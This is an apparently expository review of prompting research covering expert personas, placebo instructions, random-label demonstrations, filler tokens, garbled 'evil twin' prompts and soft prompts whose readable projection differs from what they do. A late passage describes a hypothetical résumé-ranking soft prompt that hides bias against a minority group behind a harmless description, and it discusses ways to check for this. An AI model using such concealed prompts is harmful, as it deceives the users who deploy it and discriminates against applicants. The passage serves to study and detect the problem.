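Roles have clearer effects on open-ended answers. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 5. With the best method of choosing a role, the rating for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy hardly changed (4.05 to 4.01). The answers also became longer, with more caveats and technical terms, which a reader could easily mistake for greater knowledge.

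Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found a larger cost in current models. They took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and wrote a version of each without it. Both versions included rules that a program could check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A language model judged the other qualities. These are the changes, in percentage points, when the prompt included the role:

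| Model | Domain correctness | Expert depth | Following the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.6 | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +9.1 | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.5 | +1.0 | −30.1 |

The gains in depth remained after controlling for length, but they were close to zero for two of these five models. Every model became much worse at following the rules. A reader would be unlikely to expect this effect from "You are a cardiologist", which contains no instruction to ignore a ban on commas. The correctness scores are less certain because they depend on the judging model's knowledge.

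Some roles have the effect they describe when they describe a behavior. In Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, a "Safety Monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused on one benchmark from 53.2 to 70.9 percent. Models can already refuse requests, so a role only has to make them do it more often. Expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 71.6 percent to 68.0 percent with a minimal description and 66.3 percent with a long one.

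Hu and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to reason by training on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Every role, whatever its field, improved the models' ratings for reasoning, coding and science. The researchers think the extra text made the models reason for longer, in which case the described expertise was irrelevant.

### Removing the role from an optimized prompt

Automatic searches often produce prompts that begin with a role. Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic to Modular*, tested what that part contributes. Their optimizer, SAPO, divides a prompt into a role, context, tasks and an output format. After optimizing prompts for five tasks, they removed the role and measured the score again:

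| Task | What the score measures | Change without the role (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | similarity to a reference answer | +2.1 |
| CommonGen, sentences from given words | similarity to a reference sentence | −0.2 |
| XSUM, news summaries | similarity to a reference summary | −1.0 |
| TweetEval (TEval), sentiment of tweets | F1, which combines two kinds of classification error | −7.4 |
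| GSM8K, math problems | exact match with the right answer | −8.0 |

The same kind of sentence seems to help on some tasks and hurt on others. One guess is that the role made answers on SQuADv2 wordier, which would lower their similarity to a short reference answer without making them wrong. Kulin and colleagues don't give margins of error for these changes, so the 2-point gain could be noise.

The 8-point loss on GSM8K suggests that a role can raise accuracy, but the loss may come from removing information about the task rather than the character. A role in an optimized prompt may also name the task, as "You are a summarization assistant" does, and deleting it then removes both. Replacing the role with a different character who has the same job would show whether accuracy depended on the character or the task information.

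## Does irrelevant or meaningless text work as well as a real instruction?

On some tasks, an irrelevant sentence improves a model's performance as much as a real instruction does. Researchers find such cases by replacing the instruction with placebo text. This tests the effect of meaning more sharply than changing the role in a prompt, because a police officer is still a role, while a remark about soup stock has nothing to do with the task. When the placebo works as well as the instruction, the model has usually inferred the task from something else, such as the form of the question or the examples.

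### A remark about soup stock

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested whether instructions help models the way they help people. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, a report that nobody has found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq doesn't imply that somebody has.

The researchers wrote more than 30 templates that put different text around the two sentences, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no". They ran eight tests with models ranging from ALBERT (235 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). The last column counts the tests in which real instructions, such as "Are we justified in saying that…?", did significantly better than the other text.

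| Kind of template | Example of the added text | Tests won by real instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Related but wrong task | Can that be paraphrased as…? | 4 of 8 |
| Unrelated task | Is this a sports news? | 3 of 8 |
| Irrelevant sentence | If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. | 0 of 8 |
| No added text | (none) | 7 of 8 |

Every model did about as well with irrelevant sentences as with real instructions. Webson and Pavlick note that the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove there was none, but the differences they measured were too small to matter in practice.

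The models in these tests also received between 4 and 256 examples with correct answers. GPT-3 was given them in its prompt, and the others were trained on them. A model can learn the task from such examples regardless of the template's wording, so the results show that the instruction added little to the examples, but not that it would be useless without them.

The templates with no added text did much worse, so the models weren't ignoring the extra words. Part of the benefit may have come from punctuation. The irrelevant templates still put the second sentence in quotation marks with a question mark after it, which suggests that it is something to judge. Punctuation had a large effect on the irrelevant templates but seemed to matter less with real instructions. Once it had at least 32 examples, ALBERT also learned nearly as fast from a template that only left a blank for the answer between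 the two sentences as it did from the average real instruction.

The researchers also tested models without any examples. Most did little better than guessing, but T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow many kinds of instructions, did well. It was the only model that scored significantly better with real instructions than with every other kind of text. But it also scored 78 percent with "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the real instructions. It was clearly doing a different task from the one it was asked to do, because all the sentences were grammatical and answering "yes" every time would have scored 52.7 percent.

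### Would a person do any better?

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on 504 online workers. Each worker answered one test question, so nobody could learn the task from earlier ones. The models T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got the same questions.

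When an irrelevant complaint about inflections in Middle English was placed between the two sentences, people scored 79 percent on the original task, and the models scored between 67 and 83 percent. People can apparently infer the task from the two sentences and the yes-or-no choice, without an instruction. So if an irrelevant sentence works as well as an instruction for a model, that isn't a sign that the model reads very differently from people.

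People did respond differently from most of the models when the instructions were misleading. The researchers chose sentence pairs for which the original task and the misleading instruction had opposite answers, so each answer showed which task the person or model was doing. When asked whether the two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and scored zero on the original task. T0++ and GPT-4 did the original task every time, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 did it 60 percent of the time.

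Each misleading instruction had only five sentence pairs, so the score for any one instruction is rough. Across all ten misleading instructions, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, though its results varied a lot. This fits the idea that later models are more sensitive to what an instruction means, but four models aren't enough to establish a trend.

A small pilot study also suggests that people rely on examples over instructions when the two conflict. One student was told to judge paraphrases but received feedback based on the original task, and soon worked out the real task. When told to judge grammar and given the same feedback, one student worked out the real task and another stayed confused. The models trained on correct answers in the 2021 experiments were in a similar position, so their success with misleading templates isn't strong evidence that they misunderstood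 the words.

### Solved examples with random answers

Prompts often include a few solved examples before the question. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) kept the questions in these examples but replaced the correct answers with random ones.

The researchers used 16 examples per prompt and 26 datasets, covering classification (such as deciding whether a text is hate speech) and multiple-choice questions. Putting random answers in the examples lowered the score by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 points on multiple choice. The researchers describe the result as consistent over 12 models, counting each of six models twice because it produced answers in two ways. The direct method picks the most probable answer given the question, and the channel method picks the answer that makes the question most probable.

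In a task with two possible answers, about half of random answers will be right by chance, which still gives the model some information. Min and colleagues therefore also tested examples in which every answer was wrong. A model called MetaICL kept 92 or 100 percent of its gain from examples, depending on the task. GPT-J kept 97 percent on multiple-choice questions but lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than with no examples.

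A more serious problem is that, with the direct method, three of the six models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so wrong answers couldn't have made their results there much worse.

Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the examples:

- Replacing the questions with sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups.
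- Replacing the answers with random English words, so that the model no longer saw which answers were possible, lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. With the channel method, it made almost no difference.

The examples therefore helped mainly by showing the model what kind of text to expect and which answers to choose from. Demonstrating how to get from a question to its answer mattered least, though a reader would naturally take that to be their purpose.

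Later, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) looked more closely at the same kind of experiment and found that correct answers in the examples do matter in some settings. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) chose examples that resembled the question instead of picking them at random. Giving these examples random answers significantly lowered performance on almost all the datasets. This makes sense because the answer to a very similar question is often right for the new one too, so a model that copies it does well only if it is correct.

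### Rows of slashes that improve math scores

An irrelevant sentence still has a meaning. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) instead inserted a long row of slashes between the system prompt and a math question. The questions came from MATH-500 and AIME 2024, a much harder competition with 30 problems. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent without the slashes, averaged over five runs, and the change in percentage points with them.

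| Model | MATH-500, no slashes | Change with slashes | AIME, no slashes | Change with slashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.9 | +2.0 | 14.4 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.3 | +2.3 | 23.1 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.7 | +0.4 | 3.2 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 39.5 | +2.6 | 7.8 | +4.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 41.8 | +0.3 | 7.9 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.3 | +0.4 | 17.6 | +5.2 |

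All 12 scores rose, but only by an average of 1.3 points on MATH-500 and 2.7 points on AIME, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

It's doubtful whether the slashes would help on new questions. The effect depended on the type of token and the length and position of the row, and in at least one comparison the researchers tried several lengths and reported the best. Even with that advantage, question marks lowered the MATH-500 scores of three of the six models. The smallest model's score fell from 63.6 to 58.2 percent.

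The baseline scores, measured without any inserted tokens, also vary between experiments in the same paper. Llama's baseline on MATH-500 is 41.8 percent in one experiment, 43.0 in another and 35.4 in a third. That 7.6-point spread is far larger than any gain from inserting slashes on that benchmark.

The tokens' position mattered even more. The row of tokens raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.4 to 75.0 percent when placed between the system prompt and the question, but lowered it to 69.6 percent at the very beginning of the input and to 51.2 percent at a random position. At the end of the input, it lowered accuracy to zero because the model just repeated the tokens.

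Repeating the word "he" 55 times in the right place also helped, so the individual tokens don't have to be meaningless. Random sentences hurt performance. Shi and colleagues think this is because a varied sentence adds information that interferes with the question, while a repeated token adds almost none.

### How could slashes help?

The proposed explanation starts with attention, the step in which a model updates the vector for each token by taking a weighted average over the tokens before it. The weights add up to one. Each slash gets a small weight, which leaves a little less for the real words. Since the slashes are all alike, they also push the average in roughly the same direction. The new output of the attention step is therefore approximately

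$$\text{new output} = \lambda \cdot \text{old output} + b,$$

where $\lambda$ is slightly less than 1 and $b$ is the combined contribution of the slashes. In other words, the slashes shrink the original signal a little and shift it.

This output then goes into the next part of the layer, where an activation function sets many values close to zero. Shi and colleagues argue that the shrinking and shifting make the inputs to this function more spread out, so that fewer values end up near zero and more become large. For a small change $\Delta\lambda$, they express the spread of one input $z$ as

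$$\text{Var}[z_{\text{new}}] \approx \text{Var}[z] + 2\,\text{Cov}(z, g)\,\Delta\lambda + \text{Var}[g]\,(\Delta\lambda)^2,$$

where $g$ is the rate at which $z$ changes with $\lambda$. The last term is always positive, but the middle one can be negative, and for a small enough change it will be the larger of the two. So the spread doesn't have to increase, and the paper's own proof gives a limited range of changes for which it does. The measurements are better evidence than the formula. In three models, the first layer had fewer activations near zero and more large ones after the change, as predicted.

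The researchers suggest that this may improve math because the model underuses digits, operators and conjunctions, and increasing their activations helps it reason. They found that these tokens had more near-zero activations than other tokens in MATH-500, but they don't test the explanation separately.

They did test whether changing the activations is enough to produce the gain. Their method, called ARM, leaves the prompt alone. In the first layer, it picks out activations near zero and pushes them further from zero by random amounts. They compared it with inserted tokens on two models:

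| Model and test | Baseline | Inserted tokens | ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

ARM produced gains of a similar size, as the explanation predicts. This makes the explanation better supported than most accounts of strange prompts, which are plausible but untested.

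It's still weak support. The researchers used different ARM settings for different tests. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the range that counted as "near zero" was four times wider on GPQA Diamond than on AIME 2024. They don't describe choosing these settings on separate questions, and accuracy rose only for some combinations. In two cases where ARM didn't improve a score, they list no settings and report a change of zero. A procedure like this will tend to produce small gains even if the method does nothing.

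A real gain from ARM would show that pushing activations away from zero can help, but not that slashes help for the same reason. Researchers could test that by inserting the slashes while keeping the first-layer activations as they were without them. If the slashes then stopped helping, the explanation would be much stronger. Researchers would also need to explain why question marks, which should shrink and shift the signal in much the same way, made some models worse. Shi and colleagues say they don't know why different tokens have different effects.

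Another possibility is that extra tokens let a model do more computation before it answers, since it processes a set of vectors for every token. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that filler tokens with no information about the problem made Qwen3-235B more accurate than it was without written reasoning, though they helped less than written reasoning did.

Here too, the choice of filler made a big difference. In one experiment with ten solved examples, the model got 90.6 percent of multiplication problems right. Adding Fibonacci numbers improved this by 1.5 percent, while adding names of animals, fruits or colors lowered accuracy almost to zero. The paper concludes that some fillers change what kind of text the model produces instead of just giving it room to compute. A list of fruits might lead it to go on listing fruits.

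### Unreadable prompts that imitate readable ones

Placebo experiments replace an instruction and check whether accuracy stays the same. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter test by looking for unreadable prompts that would make a model produce nearly the same range of outputs as an ordinary prompt.

They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average drop in an output's log-probability when prompt $p$ replaces the original prompt $p^*$:

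$$D(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big].$$

It is zero only if the two prompts give every output the same probability. The search swapped one token at a time, using gradients to find replacements that made the original prompt's outputs more likely.

For "Describe the star formation process.", the search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from 100 outputs, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. So a prompt with nearly the same meaning as the original can differ from it much more in effect than gibberish does.

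"Nearly the same" needs some qualification. If the logarithms are natural, a divergence of 4.4 means a typical output is about 80 times less likely with the garbled prompt. Over an output of 100 tokens, that is a difference of only 4 or 5 percent per token. The comparison is also slightly unfair to readable text, because GPT-4 made one guess while the search tried many candidates.

The garbled prompt also has some meaning, since it contains "of stars" and something close to "effect". Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined how much such fragments contribute to a prompt's effect. They took sentences from Wikipedia, let a model continue them, and searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuation. Their main analysis covers 208 of these prompts for Pythia-6.9B, an open model.

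73 percent of the prompts could be shortened, by an average of 2.6 tokens, without changing the continuation. Many of the removed tokens were digits, punctuation or fragments of code, which were probably there only because the search had to fill ten token positions.

The last token was the most important. It could almost never be removed or replaced, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. One garbled prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended with "they". The model continued with "attack the body's own tissues." A person could probably guess roughly how that prompt would continue, even though the middle of it makes little sense.

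The researchers then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens were fillers, meaning the prompt needed a token in that position but hundreds of unrelated ones would work. Others were keywords, which had few possible replacements, and these tended to have similar meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

The four researchers could identify many of the important tokens. The tokens they marked had a median of 2 possible replacements, compared with 15 for the others. But the researchers had already seen the continuations, so although the prompts make some sense in hindsight, a reader might not have been able to predict their effects.

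*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) measured how much the output distribution changed when tokens were removed one at a time. In both garbled and natural prompts, one token usually had far more influence than the rest, and it was often punctuation. In "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", removing the final period caused a divergence of 14.8, compared with 7.7 for "Tom" and 2.1 for "played", though few readers would pick the period as the most important part of the sentence. Ablation results therefore need careful interpretation, because a token can have a large effect on what comes next without contributing much to the meaning.

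Garbled and natural prompts with similar effects produce different activations inside the model. Melamed and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a small number of activations, and these distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy. The researchers expected the garbled prompts to depend more on those activations, but setting them to zero weakened both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the internal differences explain how the garbled prompts work.

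If a readable placebo and a real instruction lead to the same accuracy, the model may still have reached its answers in different ways.

### What a matching placebo leaves open

If irrelevant or meaningless text works as well as a real instruction, the model didn't need the instruction's meaning on that task, just as a person who has worked out the task from the question doesn't need the instruction. The model may still be able to use the meaning, and may do so on other tasks.

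Meaning had a large effect in one of Webson and Pavlick's own experiments. They kept the instruction the same but swapped the answer words, so that "no" stood for "the second sentence follows" and "yes" for "it doesn't". After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 points lower than with the normal answer words, a far larger difference than those between kinds of template. Something besides meaning also mattered, because models learned more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", although those pairs mean much the same here.

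Irrelevant or meaningless text also fails when the prompt needs to change how a model answers. Kojima's irrelevant phrases failed on arithmetic problems that made the task clear but didn't indicate that the model should write out its steps.

The best way to test whether a model can use an instruction's meaning is to pair the same input with two instructions that call for different answers, as Webson and colleagues did with their misleading questions. If the answer changes to match the instruction, the meaning had an effect. A placebo test that measures only accuracy would miss this effect whenever the input makes one task the obvious default.

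For an optimized prompt, the placebo test is most useful one sentence at a time. Each sentence should be replaced with several placebos of the same length in the same place, because a single placebo can mislead. A row of slashes may raise accuracy slightly, while a list of fruits may lower it drastically. The test should also measure more than the score the search used. A sentence such as "Never guess a customer's account number" might not improve accuracy on ordinary questions, so a placebo would score just as well on them, and the difference would appear only when a customer left the number out.

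## Can a soft prompt solve one task while reading as another?

Yes, a soft prompt can make a model classify movie reviews even though the words nearest to its vectors form an instruction for a different task or a line of computer code. Khashabi and colleagues deliberately trained hundreds of such prompts and called the mismatch "prompt waywardness". Unlike the garbled text of an "evil twin" prompt, these readable words are never part of the model's input.

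### From vectors to words

A toy example with two coordinates shows how nearest-neighbor projection can mislead. As in Khashabi and colleagues' experiments, the projection maps each vector to the word whose embedding has the highest dot product with it (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). The vocabulary has two words, "good" at (1, 0) and "bad" at (0, 1). The soft prompt is a single vector, and the model answers "yes" whenever the vector's second coordinate is above 0.5.

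| Vector | Dot product with "good" | Dot product with "bad" | Reading | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | good | no |
| (1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.9 | good | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | bad | yes |

The vector (1, 0.9) reads as "good" under both Euclidean and cosine distance, but the model responds to it as it does to "bad". Typing "good" wouldn't reproduce the behavior, because the model would receive (1, 0) and answer "no". Real embeddings leave much more room for such hidden differences because they have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

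Soft prompts from ordinary training usually don't project to readable text. In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a blog post about Google's Gemma 3 4B model, a researcher trained four vectors to have the same effect as the instruction "Be concise." The nearest tokens were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean that mean "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became". Even these were a poor match, with a cosine similarity to the soft prompt of only about 0.09 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A reader would learn nothing about the task from these words, but wouldn't be misled either.

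### Training a prompt to read as something else

The waywardness hypothesis covers any language model, any task and any chosen text. It predicts that some soft prompt reads as exactly that text and still does the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. In symbols, for a chosen text $t$ there is a soft prompt $\tilde{p}$ such that

$$\text{proj}(\tilde{p}) = t \quad \text{and} \quad |\ell(\tilde{p}) - \ell(p^*)| < \Delta.$$

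Here proj is the projection, $\ell$ is the loss (a measure of error) on test questions, and $p^*$ is the best soft prompt with no constraint on how it reads. $\Delta$ is a small number that depends on the model, the task and the prompt's length.

To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty to ordinary soft prompt training. Gradient descent minimized

$$\ell(p) + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert v_l - E_{t_l} \rVert^2,$$

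where $L$ is the number of tokens, $v_l$ is the soft prompt's vector at position $l$, and $E_{t_l}$ is the embedding of the chosen text's token at that position. The penalty grows as the vectors move away from the chosen text, and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts. With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary training.

The main experiment used $\gamma = 0.01$, so moving the toy vector from (1, 0) to (1, 0.9) adds only 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.0081 to the total loss. Training will make the move if doing so reduces the task loss by more than 0.0081.

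The researchers used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They picked 62 texts unrelated to the tasks. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. For each pairing of a text with a dataset, they trained three soft prompts with different random seeds, 930 in all. Each soft prompt had a control with the same length and starting point, trained without the penalty.

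| Dataset | Task | Ordinary soft prompt (%) | Wayward soft prompt (%) | Relative drop (%) | Word overlap with the chosen text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | positive or negative movie review | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | movie review on a five-step scale | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 |
| AGNews | topic of a news article | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.4 |
| Subj | subjective or objective sentence | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 95.9 |
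| TREC | type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 86.1 |

On four of the five datasets, the readings matched at least 94 percent of the chosen text, and accuracy fell by 2 percent or less. TREC was the exception, possibly because it is hard to train any effective soft prompt for it.

On every dataset, accuracy fell more when the chosen text was an instruction for another task (2.2 percent on average) than when it was a random sentence (0.6 percent). This may be because vectors close to a competing instruction keep some of its effect. But the soft prompts for instructions also matched their text slightly better on four of the five datasets, so their accuracy may have fallen more because they stayed closer to the text.

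### Stray words, short prompts and larger models

An overlap of about 94 percent usually means one wrong word, and some of the wrong words look like traces of the real task. For SST-5, one chosen sentence ended in "passive sheep", but one soft prompt trained on it read "terrible sheep". Another chosen text was a short C++ function, and "terrible" appeared in the middle of the code.

"Terrible" is a natural label for the lowest of the five ratings, so moving a vector toward it probably helped the model choose among the labels. Accuracy was 53.6 percent with "terrible sheep" and 51.2 percent with a soft prompt that matched the sentence perfectly. In the code example, accuracy was 52.0 percent with the stray word and 50.5 percent without it. The researchers selected these single examples, so the differences are rough.

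Stray words in a prompt are not a dependable clue to its task. "Terrible" might suggest sentiment, but others, such as "GoPro", had no obvious connection to the task, and perfect matches also worked.

Short texts were harder to imitate. On AGNews, the overlap stayed below 60 percent when the text had four tokens, probably because four vectors are too few to do the task and still stay close to the text. With 14 tokens or more, the readings matched the text almost perfectly and accuracy hardly fell.

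The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models. On SST-2, the relative drop in accuracy was 1.2 percent for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), 0.5 to 0.7 percent for the two middle sizes, and 0.2 percent for the largest (1.5 billion). For each size, the researchers chose a value of $\gamma$ that kept the overlap above 98 percent.

### Does a true description help?

If a soft prompt's nearest words were closely related to the task it performs, a prompt that reads as a true description of the task should lose less accuracy than one that reads as irrelevant text. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five true descriptions of the task for each dataset and trained soft prompts to read like them. Accuracy fell by a relative average of 1.6 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent for the irrelevant texts.

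Results on individual datasets vary around the averages. On TREC, true descriptions reduced performance by 0.5 percent and irrelevant texts by 2.3 percent. On Subj, true descriptions reduced it more than irrelevant texts did, by 4.1 percent compared with 1.5 percent. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each dataset had only five descriptions.

The drop also measures only how much the penalty lowered scores, not how well the soft prompts did overall. On AGNews, soft prompts that read as true descriptions scored 90.4 percent, and those that read as irrelevant texts scored 87.3 percent. Their controls differed by about as much, so the true descriptions may have been better starting points. A true reading gave no consistent advantage across all five datasets, where the two kinds of soft prompt averaged 81.1 and 80.7 percent.

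### Why one text fits so many soft prompts

The projection must map many vectors to the same word, because vectors vary continuously and the vocabulary is finite. If the nearest other word embedding is at distance $d$ from "good", then every vector within $d/2$ of "good" is closer to "good" than to any other word, and there are infinitely many such vectors. Khashabi and colleagues prove this for any distance measure that obeys the usual geometric rules.

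The dot product they used doesn't obey those rules, because it favors long embeddings. If the toy vocabulary also contained "great" at (2, 0), the vector for "good" would read as "great", because its dot product with "great" is 2 and with "good" is only 1. The conclusion still holds, because when one word has the highest dot product by a clear margin, a small enough change to the vector doesn't change which word it reads as.

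This explains why many soft prompts share a reading, but not why some of them do a completely different task. The researchers attribute that to the model's depth, since a soft prompt enters before the first layer and each later layer can build on small differences in its vectors. They cite the results for larger models as support, but this evidence is only suggestive because larger GPT-2 models also have longer embeddings, which give the search more numbers to adjust.

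A soft prompt can read as almost anything, but there are limits to what it can do. Petrov et al. (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, show that a soft prompt can't change how much attention the input's tokens get relative to one another. It can only shift the output of an attention layer in a fixed direction. It can therefore bring out or combine skills the model already has, as it probably did when GPT-2 judged movie reviews, but it can't teach a task that needs new attention patterns. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) also finds limits that only changes to the model's parameters can overcome, although its experiments confirm that vectors outside the vocabulary can be very effective.

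### What the experiment doesn't show

Khashabi and colleagues chose the texts, started the search at them, and penalized movement away from them. Their result shows that misleading soft prompts exist and are easy to find when someone looks for them, but not that ordinary training produces clear English with the wrong meaning.

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (2023), found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and warned that comparing the two directly may mislead. Their result is compatible with finding effective soft prompts right next to ordinary sentences, because effective soft prompts exist in many places and the penalty determines which of them the search finds.

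A misleading reading could also arise by accident. Developers sometimes start training from the embeddings of real words. If the vectors don't move far, the projection will return those same words, which don't show what the training changed.

The experiment measured accuracy using the vectors themselves. Typing the projected words gives the model the words' own embeddings, which are a different input. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that typing them loses all of the soft prompt's gain. They propose three measures of how faithful a reading is: the distance between the vectors and the words' embeddings, the difference in the model's outputs, and the difference in accuracy. Wayward prompts do well on the first measure because the penalty keeps the distance small. Most of them would presumably fail the other two, since a C++ function typed before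 a movie review, for example, gives a model no reason to rate the review.

So waywardness is a problem for nearest-neighbor projection, but not for every readable prompt. The text of a typed discrete prompt determines its vectors exactly, so the model receives the same prompt a person reads. The prompt's effect can still differ from its surface meaning, as it did for many prompts in earlier sections, but for other reasons.

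Wayward prompts also exist in image models. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 kinds of object, using models that generate, detect or classify images. One embedding was closest to the word "cat" but made the image generator Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Embeddings near unrelated words worked about as well as embeddings near related ones. The trained embeddings mostly affected the last layers of the part of the model that processes text, and each worked only for a particular model and starting word. Trabucco and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that cause a large error.

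### A harmless reading for a harmful prompt

Khashabi and colleagues describe how waywardness could hide discrimination. In their example, a company sells a soft prompt that ranks résumés by qualifications but also works against applicants from a minority group, whether or not the company intended it. To reassure customers, the company shows them the projected text, a harmless description of ranking résumés. The customers try the prompt on a few résumés, none from applicants in that group, and notice nothing wrong.

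The scenario is hypothetical, and the researchers didn't train a prompt with a hidden bias. But the company would need to attach a chosen text to a working soft prompt, and the researchers showed that doing this reduces accuracy very little.

The customers could check the soft prompt by typing in its harmless description and comparing the resulting ranking with the soft prompt's. If the rankings differ, the description doesn't fully account for what the soft prompt does. But the customers could still miss the bias if they compare rankings only on the same few résumés.

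### Forcing the words to make sense

Khashabi and colleagues point out that searching for vectors that both work well and project to fluent text doesn't solve the problem, because a wayward prompt meets both conditions. The search has to score the words themselves rather than nearby vectors.

Patel and colleagues tried two methods that do this. The first, PEZ, keeps a soft prompt in the background but tests the nearest real tokens at each step. With T5-small on yes-or-no reading questions, it reached 38 percent accuracy, the same as no prompt, while the best soft prompts reached 62 percent. Since 38 and 62 add to 100, the model may have answered "no" every time in one case and "yes" every time in the other, so this comparison shows little about PEZ or soft prompts.

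The second method, RLPrompt, uses reinforcement learning to choose real tokens. Patel and colleagues added a reward for low perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns the text high probability. The task was to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, where guessing gives about 50 percent accuracy.

| Length and reward | Accuracy (%) | Example of a resulting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, accuracy only | 81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
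| 5 tokens, accuracy and a little for low perplexity | 71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 5 tokens, low perplexity only | 50 | Site Style Set Style : |

The extra reward lowered accuracy by 10 points without producing a sentence that anyone could understand. With 15 tokens, the search lowered perplexity by repeating "Site", "Manager" and "State". This is a clear case of reward hacking, since repeated words are easy to predict but don't mean anything. Patel and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and readability. However, their models were very small, and perplexity is a poor measure of whether a person can understand a text, so the trade-off may come from the method.

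*Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification* (2024) describes a soft prompt as a weighted mixture of concepts instead of a single text. The mixtures performed about as well as the original soft prompts on three datasets. But the paper also proves that a suitable mixture always exists, so finding one isn't evidence that the model uses those concepts.

### Asking the model to describe its own soft prompt

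Newer methods let the model process the soft prompt first, and then ask it for a description. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, call their version InSPEcT. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the activations at one layer.
2. Give the model a separate text that lists descriptions of several other tasks and ends with a row of placeholder tokens.
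3. Replace the placeholders' activations at some layer with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If it has processed the soft prompt as a task, it should add a description of that task to the list.

The researchers tested this on two Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For a sentiment task, one description was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions generally matched the task more closely when the soft prompt did better at it. Longer soft prompts also gave better descriptions. The researchers left TREC out of the results because its accuracy and descriptions were both poor.

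InSPEcT may also reveal shortcuts. The researchers trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in this dataset are associated with particular answers. For example, "outside" is associated with the answer that the second sentence follows from the first. When the researchers asked which features the soft prompt used, such words began to appear in the responses early in training.

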